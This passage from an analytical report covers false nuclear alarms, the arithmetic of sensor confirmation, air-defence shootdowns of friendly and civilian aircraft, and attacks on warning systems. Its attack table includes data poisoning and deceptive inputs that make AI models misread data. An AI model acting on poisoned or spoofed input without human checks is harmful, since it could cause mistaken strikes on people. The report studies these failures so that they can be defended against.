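| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine missiles |
| 14 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a conference |
| 15 | NORAD judges the information false |
| 24 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a threat assessment conference |
| 26 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 29 | NORAD gives its formal "no" |
| 33 | Strategic Air Command ends its alert |

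Hart and Goldwater say the command posts recognised the error within minutes. The sensors had detected no missiles, and the numbers varied between posts and did not fit any pattern a real attack would produce. At one point a screen, probably the Pentagon's, showed 220 ICBMs as having already landed.

It still took thirty-three minutes to end the alert, slightly longer than a Soviet ICBM needed to reach the United States. The senators say the purpose of the late threat assessment conference was to make sure everyone knew there was no danger. Podvig finds this explanation too generous. He thinks officers who already disbelieved the data should have stopped much earlier, but they had a checklist that gave them no way to say they did not trust the display.

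His criticism is stronger for 6 June. NORAD was rerunning the same equipment to reproduce the fault when the false missile warnings returned. Strategic Air Command sent its crews to their aircraft a second time and kept the alert going for thirteen minutes after the conference ended.

The Press (1980) reported a claim by the Soviet news agency TASS that the world had been "on the brink of a nuclear war" for several minutes. Hart and Goldwater denied that the United States had come close. The evidence supports them, because bomber crews started their engines but did not take off, and nobody brought in the president. A missile force designed to fire when it received NORAD's message would have had no intermediate step like starting engines. The report of 200 missiles would have reached it within eighteen seconds, but NORAD's denial would have arrived only after about three minutes.

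The chip may not be the whole explanation. Podvig points out that extra twos do not explain why one screen showed 9,000 missiles on 28 May and another showed 6 on 6 June. Defense Secretary Harold Brown also told Carter that engineers could not make the suspect chip fail again. He warned Carter to expect another false alert from some unrelated fault, but said there was no chance of an irreversible action.

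Afterwards NORAD changed the test message so that it no longer looked like an attack, and installed a display of the messages it was sending. Strategic Air Command had required its duty officer to alert the bombers on any indication of attack, but it changed its rules so that in most conditions he first had to compare NORAD's message with the direct sensor data. This made the response slightly slower and a repeat of the events of June much less likely.

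### Petrov and the Soviet satellites, 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of a Soviet early-warning bunker south of Moscow when the computers reported American missile launches, apparently five. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes a period of high tension, when the United States was preparing to deploy new missiles in Europe. The reports came from Oko, a satellite network that detected the heat of rocket engines. The usual explanation is that one satellite registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as a launch.

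Oko had entered service in late 1982 before it was fully ready, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018). Petrov spent most of his working time improving its software, so he had good reason to know its weaknesses. He also expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, and he reported the alarm as false. *Physics Today* reports that the ground radars, which would have detected real missiles some minutes later, showed nothing unusual.

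Horowitz writes that nuclear war "could have easily resulted" if Petrov had trusted the machine. Podvig disagrees, although he praises Petrov's judgement. The computer sent its alarm up the chain automatically, and at least three more command levels would have assessed it, ending with the General Staff. Podvig thinks that even if all of them had believed it, they would at most have issued a preliminary command that prepared the forces to retaliate. The forces would then have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before launching missiles.

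Bruce Blair thought that Soviet leaders with only a couple of minutes to decide would have retaliated, a view that reflects the two men's wider disagreement over Soviet launch on warning. Petrov's report mattered because it gave his superiors a reason to doubt the computer. Neither account supports the popular image of one officer who could start or prevent a war.

A system that acted on the satellite data alone would have skipped both his judgement and the radar check. By the American timings given earlier, radar may not confirm an ICBM attack until thirteen minutes after the satellite report.

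### Checks that take longer than the missile

Satellites needed six minutes to expose the 1979 error. An ICBM's flight lasts much longer than that, but a missile launched from a submarine might arrive sooner. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* describes an alarm about a single missile launched off the coast of Oregon. Odom said it made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes". This was probably the alarm of 3 October 1979, when a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon mistook a falling rocket body for a submarine missile.

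If a check takes six minutes and only four are available, a country whose forces might not survive an attack has to shorten the check. A direct line from each sensor to each command post helps, but some evidence takes time to appear, such as a second radar contact or the absence of an expected explosion.

### What a second sensor is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much a check can change a president's estimate, *p*, that an attack is real. Let *q* be the chance of an attack in a given period before any alarm, *d* the chance that the sensor detects a real attack, and *f* the chance of a false alarm when there is none. After an alarm,

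*p* = *dq* / (*dq* + *f*(1 − *q*)).

Suppose the chance of an attack on any given day (*q*) is 1 in 100,000, the chance that the sensor detects an attack (*d*) is 99%, and the chance of a false alarm on a quiet day (*f*) is 1 in 1,000. An attack would then happen about once every 270 years and a false alarm about once every three years. In ten million days there would be 100 attacks, of which the sensor would detect 99, and about 10,000 false alarms. Only about 1% of the alarms would be real, even though the sensor is right on 99.9% of quiet days.

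The table adds other sensors that are just as good. A shared false alarm is one whose cause affects all of them.

| Evidence | Real attacks | False alarms | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor reports an attack | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Two independent sensors report it | 98 | 10 | 91% |
| Two sensors, 1 in 100 false alarms shared | 98 | 110 | 47% |
| Two sensors, 1 in 10 false alarms shared | 98 | 1,009 | 9% |
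| Three sensors, 1 in 10 false alarms shared | 97 | 1,000 | 9% |
| One sensor reports it, an independent one does not | 1 | 9,990 | 0.01% |

In the earlier model, if a mistaken launch is as bad as losing the whole force, the president should launch only when the probability of a real attack is above 0.53 for a force of which 10% would survive, or above 0.95 for one of which 95% would. After one sensor's alarm, the probability is far below both thresholds. Two independent alarms raise it to 0.91, which is high enough to launch the vulnerable force but not the survivable one. If the two sensors share a tenth of their false alarms, the probability is only 0.09, and the president should launch neither force.

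A president who wrongly believes that the sensors are independent could therefore launch on evidence that is wrong ten times out of eleven. Adding a third sensor with the same weakness hardly helps. Cutting the shared false alarms from one in ten to one in a hundred raises the probability that the attack is real from 9% to 47%, which is still below the launch threshold for a vulnerable force.

Common-cause failures are hard to notice because they make separate reports agree. In November 1979, every command post received the same simulated attack, so their agreement was not evidence that the attack was real. The faulty chip in June 1980 put different numbers on different screens, which helped to expose the error. The chip was in the line that carried the combined results from satellites and radars. Although these sensors detect different things, a fault in that line can make both appear to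 report an attack, so counting the sensors that agree can mislead.

The last row of the table shows that if staff wait a few minutes and a second sensor detects nothing, the chance of an attack falls from one in 100 to about one in 10,000. This holds only if the sensor is working and could have detected the missiles. An attacker may destroy or deceive it, so staff have to distinguish a radar that detects nothing from one that has stopped reporting.

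These numbers are illustrative, and the real warning system performed worse. False indications caused three of the four threat assessment conferences in 1979 and early 1980, or about one every six months. The fourth concerned real Soviet missiles on a training flight. The results depend just as much on the assumed chance of attack. If a crisis raised it to 1 in 1,000 a day, two alarms from sensors that share a tenth of their false alarms would again be about 91% likely to mean an attack. Shared false alarms that a president can safely ignore on an ordinary day could then lead to a mistaken launch.

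### What machine learning could improve

The US armed forces hope that machine learning will remove many false alarms before they reach a conference. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), an article for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, describes software that the defence contractor Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether the object is likely to be a missile. Other software could compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of past ones, or find unusual readings that point to a broken sensor.

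Saltini and colleagues expect programs that combine data from several sensors to reduce false alarms and confirm real threats faster. Both works describe plans and expectations more than measured results, but the expectations are reasonable. Warning satellites in 1980 already compared heat signals with those of earlier Soviet launches, and thousands of harmless detections give a learning program many examples of what to reject.

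Suppose such software cut each sensor's false alarms from 1 in 1,000 days to 1 in 10,000. An alarm from one sensor would then be real about 9% of the time, up from 1%, and staff would have a tenth as many false alarms to check. An alarm from both sensors would be real about half the time if the false alarms they share also fell tenfold, but still only 9% of the time if the software removed only the errors that affect one sensor.

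The filter also must not reject real missiles. If detection fell from 99% to 89%, an alarm would be about as likely to be real as before, but the system would miss eleven attacks in a hundred instead of one. Hart and Goldwater called the balance between sensitivity and false alarms a "continuing problem", and machine learning does not remove it.

Some faults need only ordinary engineering. NORAD dealt with the erroneous twos in its warning messages of June 1980 by checking outgoing messages and changing their format, although a program trained to spot odd messages might have caught them.

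### Learning to recognise an attack that has never happened

No country has ever suffered a nuclear missile attack, so a machine-learning program has no real example to train on. It can learn what a launch looks like from missile tests and space rockets, but these don't show how hundreds of missiles would look together, with jamming, decoys and perhaps nuclear explosions in space.

Developers can train the program on simulated attacks, but it then learns the simulator's assumptions. Testing on simulated attacks has the same limit. To be 95% confident that a system detects at least 99% of attacks, testers would need it to detect about 300 representative attacks without a miss. They can run 300 simulations in an afternoon, but they may not know whether the simulated attacks resemble real ones.

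This also makes a confidence score hard to interpret. If the scores match a program's accuracy, about 990 of every 1,000 warnings scored at 99% should be right. Nobody can check this for nuclear attacks. The score may also measure something other than what the president needs to know. A program could correctly identify an object as a missile, with 99% confidence, when the missile is on a training flight. Agahi points out that AI may detect launches well but lack the political and military context needed to tell whether one is a threat. That context belongs in *q* in Bayes' rule, and a program trained only on sensor data lacks it.

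Unfamiliar conditions are the other difficulty. The Thule radar had been in service for four days when it detected the moon, and Oko for less than a year when it gave Petrov a false alarm. Engineers could correct for those causes once they knew about them. A learning program can also be corrected after a mistake, but retraining may change how it handles inputs that it used to get right, so staff who know where the old version fails have to learn where the new one does.

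Combining sensors in one program can also remove the independence that makes them useful. Even if a satellite and a radar both work perfectly, a single model that interprets their signals can misread an unfamiliar one and report that both have confirmed an attack. The table's figures for shared false alarms, 9% or 47%, then apply, but the people reading the screen may believe the figure is 91%.

In June 1980, duty officers could compare NORAD's message with the direct sensor data and see that the two did not match. Podvig asks what would have happened if the message had contained an assessment from a sophisticated AI program instead of random numbers. Calling NORAD might not have settled the matter if its staff did not know how the program had reached its answer. Officers could still make the comparison if the software displayed each sensor's original report, but they would need time to read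 the reports and the authority to reject the program's assessment.

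## Air defence crews and automated weapons

Air defence crews also have to judge whether a machine's report of an attack is real, but they have only seconds or minutes, and they often fire. When they hit the wrong aircraft, investigators can compare what the computer recorded with what the crew believed. Much of the public record concerns two American systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis.

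### How Patriot and Aegis divide the work

A Patriot battery defends an area on land against missiles and aircraft. Its software tracks objects, classifies them by how they fly and identifies threats. In semi-automatic mode, the operator is "in the loop" and must approve each launch. In automatic mode, the operator is "on the loop" and the software fires unless he intervenes. The Defense Science Board (2005), which reviewed Patriot's record in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, found that batteries there followed a largely automatic protocol and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

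Aegis connects a warship's radar, computers and missiles. A crew can set rules in advance under which it fires by itself, but the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes did not use it that way when they shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the missile supervisor asked the air defence coordinator to confirm the order aloud and then pressed a button to authorise firing, and the captain turned a key. Without any action from them, no missile would have launched. The Vincennes also had a close-in gun in automatic mode, with a "hold fire" setting switched on, so one crew can automate some weapons more than others.

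The label given to an unidentified object also matters. An operator on the Vincennes marked the airliner "unknown, assumed enemy" as soon as it crossed the Iranian coast, so from then on somebody had to find evidence that it was harmless.

| Accident | Deaths | Time to decide | What the crew believed | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USS Vincennes, Iran Air 655, 1988 | 290 | About 3 min 40 s | A fighter was diving at the ship | Reading of a transponder signal and of altitude |
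| Patriot, British Tornado, 2003 | 2 | About 60 s | A missile was attacking the battery | Transponder identification |
| Patriot, US Navy F/A-18, 2003 | 1 | Unclear | A ballistic missile was attacking | Classification and shared tracking |
| Iranian Tor-M1, Ukraine International 752, 2020 | 176 | About 10 s, by an Iranian general's account | A US missile was attacking | Radar alignment and the link to command |
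| USS Gettysburg, US Navy F/A-18, 2024 | 0 | Unclear | An anti-ship missile was attacking | Transponder identification and data link |

### Correct data on the Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civil and military airport. Seven minutes later, the ship shot the airliner down with two missiles.

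Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, estimated that the captain, Will Rogers, knew of a possible air threat for about three minutes and forty seconds before he decided to fire. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, put the actual decision time at under a minute, because Rogers had been focused mainly on the gunboats.

The ship's recordings differ sharply from what the crew reported.

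| | Recorded by Aegis | Reported by crew members |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude at launch | 12,950 feet, climbing | About 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed | 385 knots | 445 knots |
| Transponder | Civilian code only | Also a military code used by Iranian F-14 fighters |

Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment helps tell aircraft apart by the codes their transponders send in reply to a radio signal. The ship's identification supervisor had selected the airliner as it took off, but the equipment's listening area did not automatically move with the aircraft and stayed near the airport for almost ninety seconds. A military aircraft on the ground there probably sent the F-14 code, which unusual atmospheric conditions carried to the ship. The supervisor announced an F-14, and another operator put that label on the large screen.

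The altitude error is harder to explain. A petty officer repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending, although his console would have shown it climbing. Fogarty thought the petty officer might have mixed up range and altitude. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts new information to fit what he already expects. Several men later remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet. The airliner passed through that altitude only as it fell, 33 seconds after the first missile hit it.

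The captain's air defence adviser could have checked the altitude on his own console but did not. He told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything", because he reacted to people he knew to be reliable. The large screens that Rogers used could not display altitude. Rogers had also moved much of the responsibility for air defence from the usual coordinator to this adviser, who also had to handle radio reports to headquarters. The officer left in the coordinator's seat was inexperienced, and Crist thought the change had removed a second check.

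Opinions differed on whether these mistakes caused the shootdown. Fogarty believed that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, was less sure, because the aircraft would still have been "assumed hostile" without the F-14 label, and a hostile aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. Crist thought the report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. His view seems more likely, because Rogers was evidently still open to evidence. He had planned to fire at 20 nautical miles but held off when the ship detected no radar signals from the aircraft.

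A fully automatic Aegis might not have spared the airliner. The computer tracked the aircraft's position and altitude correctly but did not identify the aircraft, and Crowe pointed out that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify aircraft types. If the system had been set to fire on any "assumed hostile" aircraft that ignored warnings and came within 20 miles, it would have shot down the airliner about a minute and a half earlier than the crew did.

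The crew's recent experience was also misleading. In the previous month, US ships in the Gulf had challenged 150 aircraft by radio, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were commercial. But more than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the region every week, and the ships had no reason to challenge most of them.

An officer on the Vincennes stood up and said the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard. On the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, crew members thought it was a regular passenger flight, and the captain judged it no threat to his own ship. Nobody appears to have told Rogers this. One crew member on the Sides said he had told the officer in charge of the ship's weapons, but that officer did not remember hearing it.

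More speed would have done little to help the Vincennes. Rogers gained about ninety seconds by not firing at 20 miles, and checking the altitude display takes perhaps two seconds. Crowe recommended that the large screen show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, a simple change that would have shown the captain the contradiction. Fogarty made the more general point that naval weapons could reach targets too far away for the ship's sensors to evaluate, and could often react before the sensors had evaluated a target.

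### Patriot and the rarity of real targets

On 22 March 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq. A Patriot also shot down a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet during the campaign. The system had classified one of the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar, and the other as a ballistic missile. The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004) reports that the crew that fired on the Tornado had sixty seconds to decide.

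According to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report, US Central Command blamed the Tornado's faulty transponder and found that the air defence crew had followed its procedures and fired in perceived self-defence. The Defense Science Board found that the military IFF system as a whole had performed very poorly throughout the campaign, as it had in many exercises, and was "puzzled" that nobody had put enough effort into fixing it. A missing IFF reply was therefore weak evidence that an aircraft was hostile.

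Operators who doubted the software also had little other information and almost nobody to ask. The Board found that Patriot, Aegis and airborne radars lacked the links and the ability to match tracks from different sensors, although planners tended to assume that these systems shared data. Some batteries had only a weak connection even to their own battalion headquarters.

Patriot's task in Iraq made mistakes especially likely because coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, while only nine ballistic missiles threatened the areas it was defending. The Board estimated that batteries might have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If there were two million such observations, two mistaken shootdowns amount to an error rate of one in a million. But the Board describes only eleven engagements, nine of missiles and two of friendly aircraft, so about 18% of engagements were mistakes. An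 operator who has heard only the first figure will trust the system far too much when it recommends firing.

A small calculation shows when an operator's veto is worth having. Let *c* be the share of mistaken launches that the operator stops, and *w* the share of correct launches that he wrongly stops or delays until it is too late. If losing an aircraft is as bad as letting a missile through, a veto would have helped in Iraq as long as

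2*c* > 9*w*.

An operator who caught 80% of the mistakes could have blocked up to about 18% of the correct launches and still have done more good than harm. In an attack by 200 missiles, with the same two friendly aircraft at risk, he could block no more than 0.8%. The Board accepted that heavy missile attacks would require a largely automatic design, but called it a poor match for Iraq, where it wanted operators to have more control. The best default therefore depends on how many missiles and friendly aircraft a crew expects. A crew that expects missiles with chemical warheads should also count a missed missile as much worse than a lost aircraft, which lowers the share of correct launches an operator can block before doing more harm than good.

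Faster software would have given the crews a few more seconds to decide, but the classification would still have been wrong. With reliable transponders and shared radar tracks, they would have had a reason to doubt it. The Board also recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft, which help even when a transponder fails.

### A rule that nothing enforced

Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 left Tehran on 8 January 2020, a few hours after Iran fired missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops. Iranian air defence crews were expecting retaliation, and one of them fired at the airliner shortly after take-off. WGBH's *Iranian report details chain of mistakes in shooting down Ukrainian passenger plane* (2020) says Iran eventually admitted mistaking the aircraft for a US missile.

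Binnie reports in *Misaligned Iranian air defence system shot down Ukrainian airliner* that the weapon, a Tor-M1, was misaligned by 107 degrees. Its display therefore showed the operator the wrong direction for the airliner. The radar had detected a real aircraft, but an aircraft climbing away from Tehran's airport could appear to be approaching from somewhere else.

According to OPSGROUP's *UIA Flight 752*, which quotes Iran's investigation, the operator classified the target as a threat, tried to report it to a coordination centre, got no answer and fired. Iranian procedures did not allow him to fire without an order if he lost contact, but nothing in the launcher prevented it. Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the aerospace force of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, said soon afterwards that the operator had ten seconds to decide.

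Other Iranian officials had known about the flight for much longer. Iran's *Factual Report* says the airport's controllers requested clearance for the Ukrainian aircraft 22 minutes before the launch, under a measure meant to help the air defence network identify civil flights. A Canadian assessment, *Command and Control Failures*, notes that Iran's civil-military coordination centre had civilian radar data and flight information for the airliner. Iran has not explained how the missile unit was connected to that centre. The companion analysis, *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752*, found no evidence of jamming and suggested that the command links or the staff handling them might have been overloaded.

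All of this depends heavily on Iran's investigation of itself. Reuters' *Iran's final report blames air defence operator error for Ukraine plane crash* (2021) reports Canada's complaint that the final report did not try to answer critical questions. The Canadian assessment also criticises Iran for examining no possible failings within the military beyond the operator's. Focusing on the operator's ten seconds draws attention away from the 22 minutes in which others could have told him what was taking off or closed the airport.

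### The Gettysburg and the missing warning about the warning system

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at US Navy F/A-18 Super Hornets that were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed a jet, but its two crew members ejected and survived. The second passed one or two plane lengths behind another jet. The Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, had attacked the ships with drones and missiles that night, and the cruiser's crew had mistaken the first jet for an anti-ship cruise missile. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the ship also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire on it.

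Link 16, the radio network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes frequent faults in the identification friend or foe (IFF) system in the same period, including out-of-date signals and replies that the system failed to match with other tracking data. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the engagements. An early-warning aircraft overhead also had radar problems.

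The crew on watch did not know that IFF was failing, and the display did not show it. They also believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, and they had labelled the two jets "unknown". The absence of a friendly reply would have been a good reason for suspicion if IFF had been working, but it meant very little while the system was broken.

A Navy officer said the IFF software fault on the Gettysburg had affected ships "across the board", and the Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. This was a common-cause failure, so a second cruiser might well have confirmed the first one's mistake.

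The investigators still held the captain responsible. They judged his decision wrong given all the information available to him, but also found that he had lost track of the situation and that his team had been unable to help him catch up. Calls to stop firing went unheard or ignored. The strike group's lawyer noticed friendly markings on the supposed missile at about the time of the launches, and then somebody radioed "Stop shooting at us". The battle watch captain gave no order to hold fire or break off an engagement for almost five minutes. The second launch came about a minute after the first, so a quick order might have prevented it.

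Gettysburg's crew acted fast enough to hit an aircraft that was coming in to land. A display that alerted them when it failed would have helped them more than acting a few seconds faster.

### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias can make people act on a machine's wrong advice, or miss something because the machine gave no alert. Patriot operators trained to accept the software's classifications were at risk of the first error. The Gettysburg's crew made an error similar to the second when it assumed that IFF and Link 16 would reveal any friendly aircraft.

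The opposite tendency, often called algorithm aversion, is unjustified distrust of a machine that performs well. The Vincennes case fits neither tendency neatly. Its officers listened to one another and did not look at the figures from Aegis, but they had never decided that the system was unreliable. A single false IFF reading had also helped to persuade them that the aircraft was hostile.

Accident reports cannot show how common these tendencies are, because investigators seldom write about crews that trusted their screens correctly, but experiments can help. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency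 levelled off among people who knew the most.

The result suggests that a short introduction to an AI tool could be worse than none, since it might give an operator confidence without much understanding. But the participants were members of the public who were not defending a ship and did not have years of drill. Horowitz and Kahn also did not randomly assign how much participants knew about AI. Those who knew more may have been more careful for other reasons, so the experiment does not prove that more training would make a Patriot crew less biased.

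Horowitz calls the goal "calibration", meaning that people's expectations of a technology match its real performance. The Gettysburg incident shows why this is hard: a system's performance can change within an evening. A crew that had correctly learned to trust working IFF needed to trust it much less on 22 December, but could not adjust without knowing about the fault.

### When a human veto works

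An operator's ability to veto wrong launches depends on the information he has. Suppose a machine's proposals to fire are wrong 10% of the time. If the operator sees only the machine's display and approves everything that looks normal on it, 10% of the launches will still be wrong. If he has separate evidence that exposes four out of five mistakes, and he blocks no correct launches, the share falls to about 2%. For Flight 752, that evidence could have been a flight schedule, and for the Gettysburg, a count of which jets had landed. Neither requires advanced technology, but the information has to reach the person deciding whether to fire before the target arrives.

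The operator also needs time to obtain that evidence, which takes much longer than pressing a button. In the sixty seconds before the Tornado shootdown, a crew might have managed one call to headquarters, which would have helped only if the line worked and somebody there knew more about the aircraft. A ship's close-in gun has two seconds to respond, which is too short for such a check. People can exercise judgement only beforehand, when they choose whether to switch on automatic fire, where to point the gun and which areas to keep aircraft out of.

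Training has to include cases in which the machine is wrong. According to slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004), Patriot simulators did not prepare operators for false targets. A crew that has seen only correct alarms in training has learned to approve them. After the Vincennes shootdown, Fogarty proposed that some target drones in live missile exercises imitate airliners, including their transponder codes, and fly close to simulated attackers. Crews also have to train with the units they will protect. The Gettysburg had operated with its strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the accident.

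People need the authority to refuse and colleagues who will listen. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists a lack of "forceful backup" on the Gettysburg among the causes. The Navy uses the phrase for crew members speaking up firmly when they see a mistake. On the Vincennes, an officer did speak up about a possible airliner, but no procedure required anyone to stop and check. A rule that let any qualified team member pause a launch, but only a few order one, would have given his doubt more weight. In a real attack, a nervous sailor could use such a rule to hold up a launch the ship needs, so it suits long-range missiles better than last-second defences.

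Officers may not use their authority to refuse a launch if they expect to suffer for it. In 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark with missiles, and the US Navy afterwards reminded its commanders in the Gulf that they could fire before being fired on. Fogarty listed the Stark among the reasons Rogers fired. He recommended no punishment for anyone on the Vincennes, and the defence secretary withdrew the one letter of censure that Crist had issued to the air defence adviser. The Gettysburg's captain, by contrast, lost his command about a month after that ship's shootdown. A captain who holds fire and is wrong may lose his ship, so he will refuse a doubtful launch more readily if he knows his superiors will also defend a reasonable decision to wait.

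## Attacks on sensors, links and AI models

Equipment that failed by accident misled the crew of the Gettysburg. An opponent can cause the same kind of failure deliberately and choose when it happens. If two independent sensors each fail one day in 1,000, both will fail on the same day about once in a million days, but an attacker who can disable both will do so on the day of the attack.

### Ways to attack a decision system

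| Attack | Effect | What staff are likely to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying a radar, antenna or data centre | Data or orders stop arriving | The loss, usually at once |
| Jamming | Noise drowns a real signal | Interference, which can look like a fault |
| Spoofing | A false signal passes for a real one | Nothing, unless another source disagrees |
| Network intrusion | An intruder reads, alters or blocks data | Possibly nothing for months |
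| Data poisoning | False training examples teach a model the wrong pattern | Nothing, until the model meets the case the attacker had in mind |
| Deceptive input | A model misreads an object or text that the attacker has altered | A confident wrong answer |

Jamming often delays the detection of an attack instead of hiding it completely. A radar echo weakens with the fourth power of the target's distance, because the pulse spreads out on the way there and again on the way back. Noise from a jammer on the target travels only one way, so it weakens with the square of the distance. At twice the distance, the echo is a sixteenth as strong and the noise a quarter as strong, so the noise is four times as strong relative to the echo. As the target gets closer, the echo eventually becomes strong enough to detect, but by then the crew has less time to decide.

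Spoofing and intrusion can do more harm than attacks that cut off data, because the data keeps arriving and looks normal. In June 1980, a faulty chip generated an attack warning, but the numbers made so little sense that officers soon doubted it. An intruder with access to the same communications line would choose believable numbers and send them to every command post.

### Blinding, paralysing and provoking

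An attacker may want the system to miss a real attack or fail to pass on an order. An attacker may also want to make the defenders doubt the system too much to act. If an intruder alters the data from one radar and lets the defenders find out, they may stop trusting any of their radars, including the ones that work. A third aim is to provoke a response by making the system report an attack that is not happening.

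Making a system harder to provoke with false reports can make it easier to blind to a real attack. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of making any one sensor report a false attack and a 10% chance of making any one sensor miss a real attack, independently of the other sensors. The attacker's chance of fooling the whole system then depends on how many sensors must report an attack before the system treats it as real.

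| Rule | Chance that false reports succeed | Chance that the system misses a real attack |
|---|---|---|
| One of two sensors | 19% | 1% |
| Two of two sensors | 1% | 19% |
| Two of three sensors | 2.8% | 2.8% |

A fast system tends to act on one sensor's report, while a cautious one waits for two. Adding a third sensor gives reasonable protection against both missed attacks and false alarms, but only while all three work. If the attacker destroys one, the defenders need a rule for the remaining two. If they still require two reports, they have a 19% chance of missing a real attack, and if they accept one, the attacker has a 19% chance of provoking them. A government therefore needs to settle the fallback rule in advance, and should be wary of one that demands less evidence after a sensor is lost. Under such a rule, an attacker who wants to start a war between two other countries could destroy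 one sensor and then deceive another.

### Why speed makes deception easier

A false report succeeds if staff don't expose it before the system acts on it. Suppose they have a 20% chance each minute of finding evidence that exposes the deception. A system that responds in ten seconds would act on about 96% of false reports, compared with 33% for one that waits five minutes and 11% for one that waits ten.

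Waiting helps much less if the attacker has also destroyed the sensors that could show a report is false. If the chance of exposing a false report falls to 2% a minute, a system that waits ten minutes will still act on 82% of such reports. A country that relies on a slower response therefore also has to protect the sensors and links it uses to check reports.

Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, a study of the modernisation of American NC3, puts resilience and redundancy ahead of "raw speed". He warns that automation could bypass the sensors needed to corroborate a first report. He compares this to the Vincennes shootdown. That is a poor example, because the ship's own system had the correct altitude and nobody looked at it. His argument fits deliberate deception better, since the correct data may not be on any screen when the first report arrives.

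### A forged cyberattack

Suppose country A protects its power grid with software that can block an intrusion and automatically attack the computers it came from. Country C wants A and country B to fight.

1. C breaks into computers in B and uses them to attack A's grid. It also copies code that B's hackers have used before.
2. A's software traces the attack to B and recognises the code.
3. Within seconds the software disables a network in B that also serves hospitals.
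4. Two days later, A's analysts find that somebody outside B was controlling the computers.
5. B has meanwhile suffered what looks like an unprovoked attack by A.

The software may have been very confident. Before looking at the evidence, suppose there is a 70% chance that B is responsible for an attack of this kind and a 30% chance that C is. If B attacks, it leaves traces pointing to itself 80% of the time. If C attacks, it forges such traces half the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that B is responsible after A finds those traces is

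0.7 × 0.8 / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5) ≈ 79%.

But if A's programmers assumed that C would forge the traces only 1% of the time, the software calculates a 99.5% probability that the traces point to the right country. That is above almost any threshold for a counterattack, although about one counterattack in five will hit the wrong country. More evidence of the same sort hardly helps, because a forger who copies the address will probably copy the code as well. The forger also needs to fool the software for only a few seconds, which is much easier than fooling analysts for two days.

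A could let the software block the intrusion at once and leave the counterattack to people. Blocking traffic from the wrong country would be a nuisance, but A could undo it in minutes. Blocking the intrusion also removes most of the need for haste, because the grid is safer while analysts look for the culprit. This approach works less well if the intruder is already inside the grid and A can stop the damage only by disabling the intruder's computers. Even then, A should expect that some attackers want it to counterattack.

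### Strikes on early-warning radars

In late May 2024, Ukrainian drones attacked two sites in Russia's strategic early-warning network, which detects ballistic missiles. Liang (2024) reports in *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars* that satellite images confirmed damage to at least one of the two radars at Armavir, east of Crimea. At Orsk, about 1,500 kilometres from Ukrainian-held territory, the images showed signs of fire around the site but no visible damage to the radar. Liang dates the Armavir attack to 22 May, while RFE/RL dates it to 23 May.

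An unnamed Ukrainian intelligence source said the radars monitored Ukrainian forces in the south. James Acton, an expert on nuclear policy, calculated that, because of the earth's curve, the Armavir radar could detect ballistic missile launches only in a narrow part of southern Ukraine, and drones or aircraft only under unlikely conditions. The source's explanation is even less convincing for the Orsk radar, which faces Kazakhstan. US officials complained to Ukraine because they feared Russia would see the strikes as an attempt to weaken its nuclear warning system, and a Russian deputy foreign minister threatened an "asymmetrical response". Whatever Ukraine intended, Russia could no longer rely on the damaged radar to help check a report of a nuclear attack from the south.

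Radars took much more damage in Iran's war with the United States and Israel, which began on 28 February 2026. By 18 March, ABC News had counted at least ten strikes on radar sites, using satellite images and verified videos (*US and allied radar sites in the Middle East struck*, 2026). The table combines its findings with those of Military Times (2026).

| Target | Date | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
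| Satellite terminals at the US Fifth Fleet's base, Bahrain | 28 February | Damage to large terminals |
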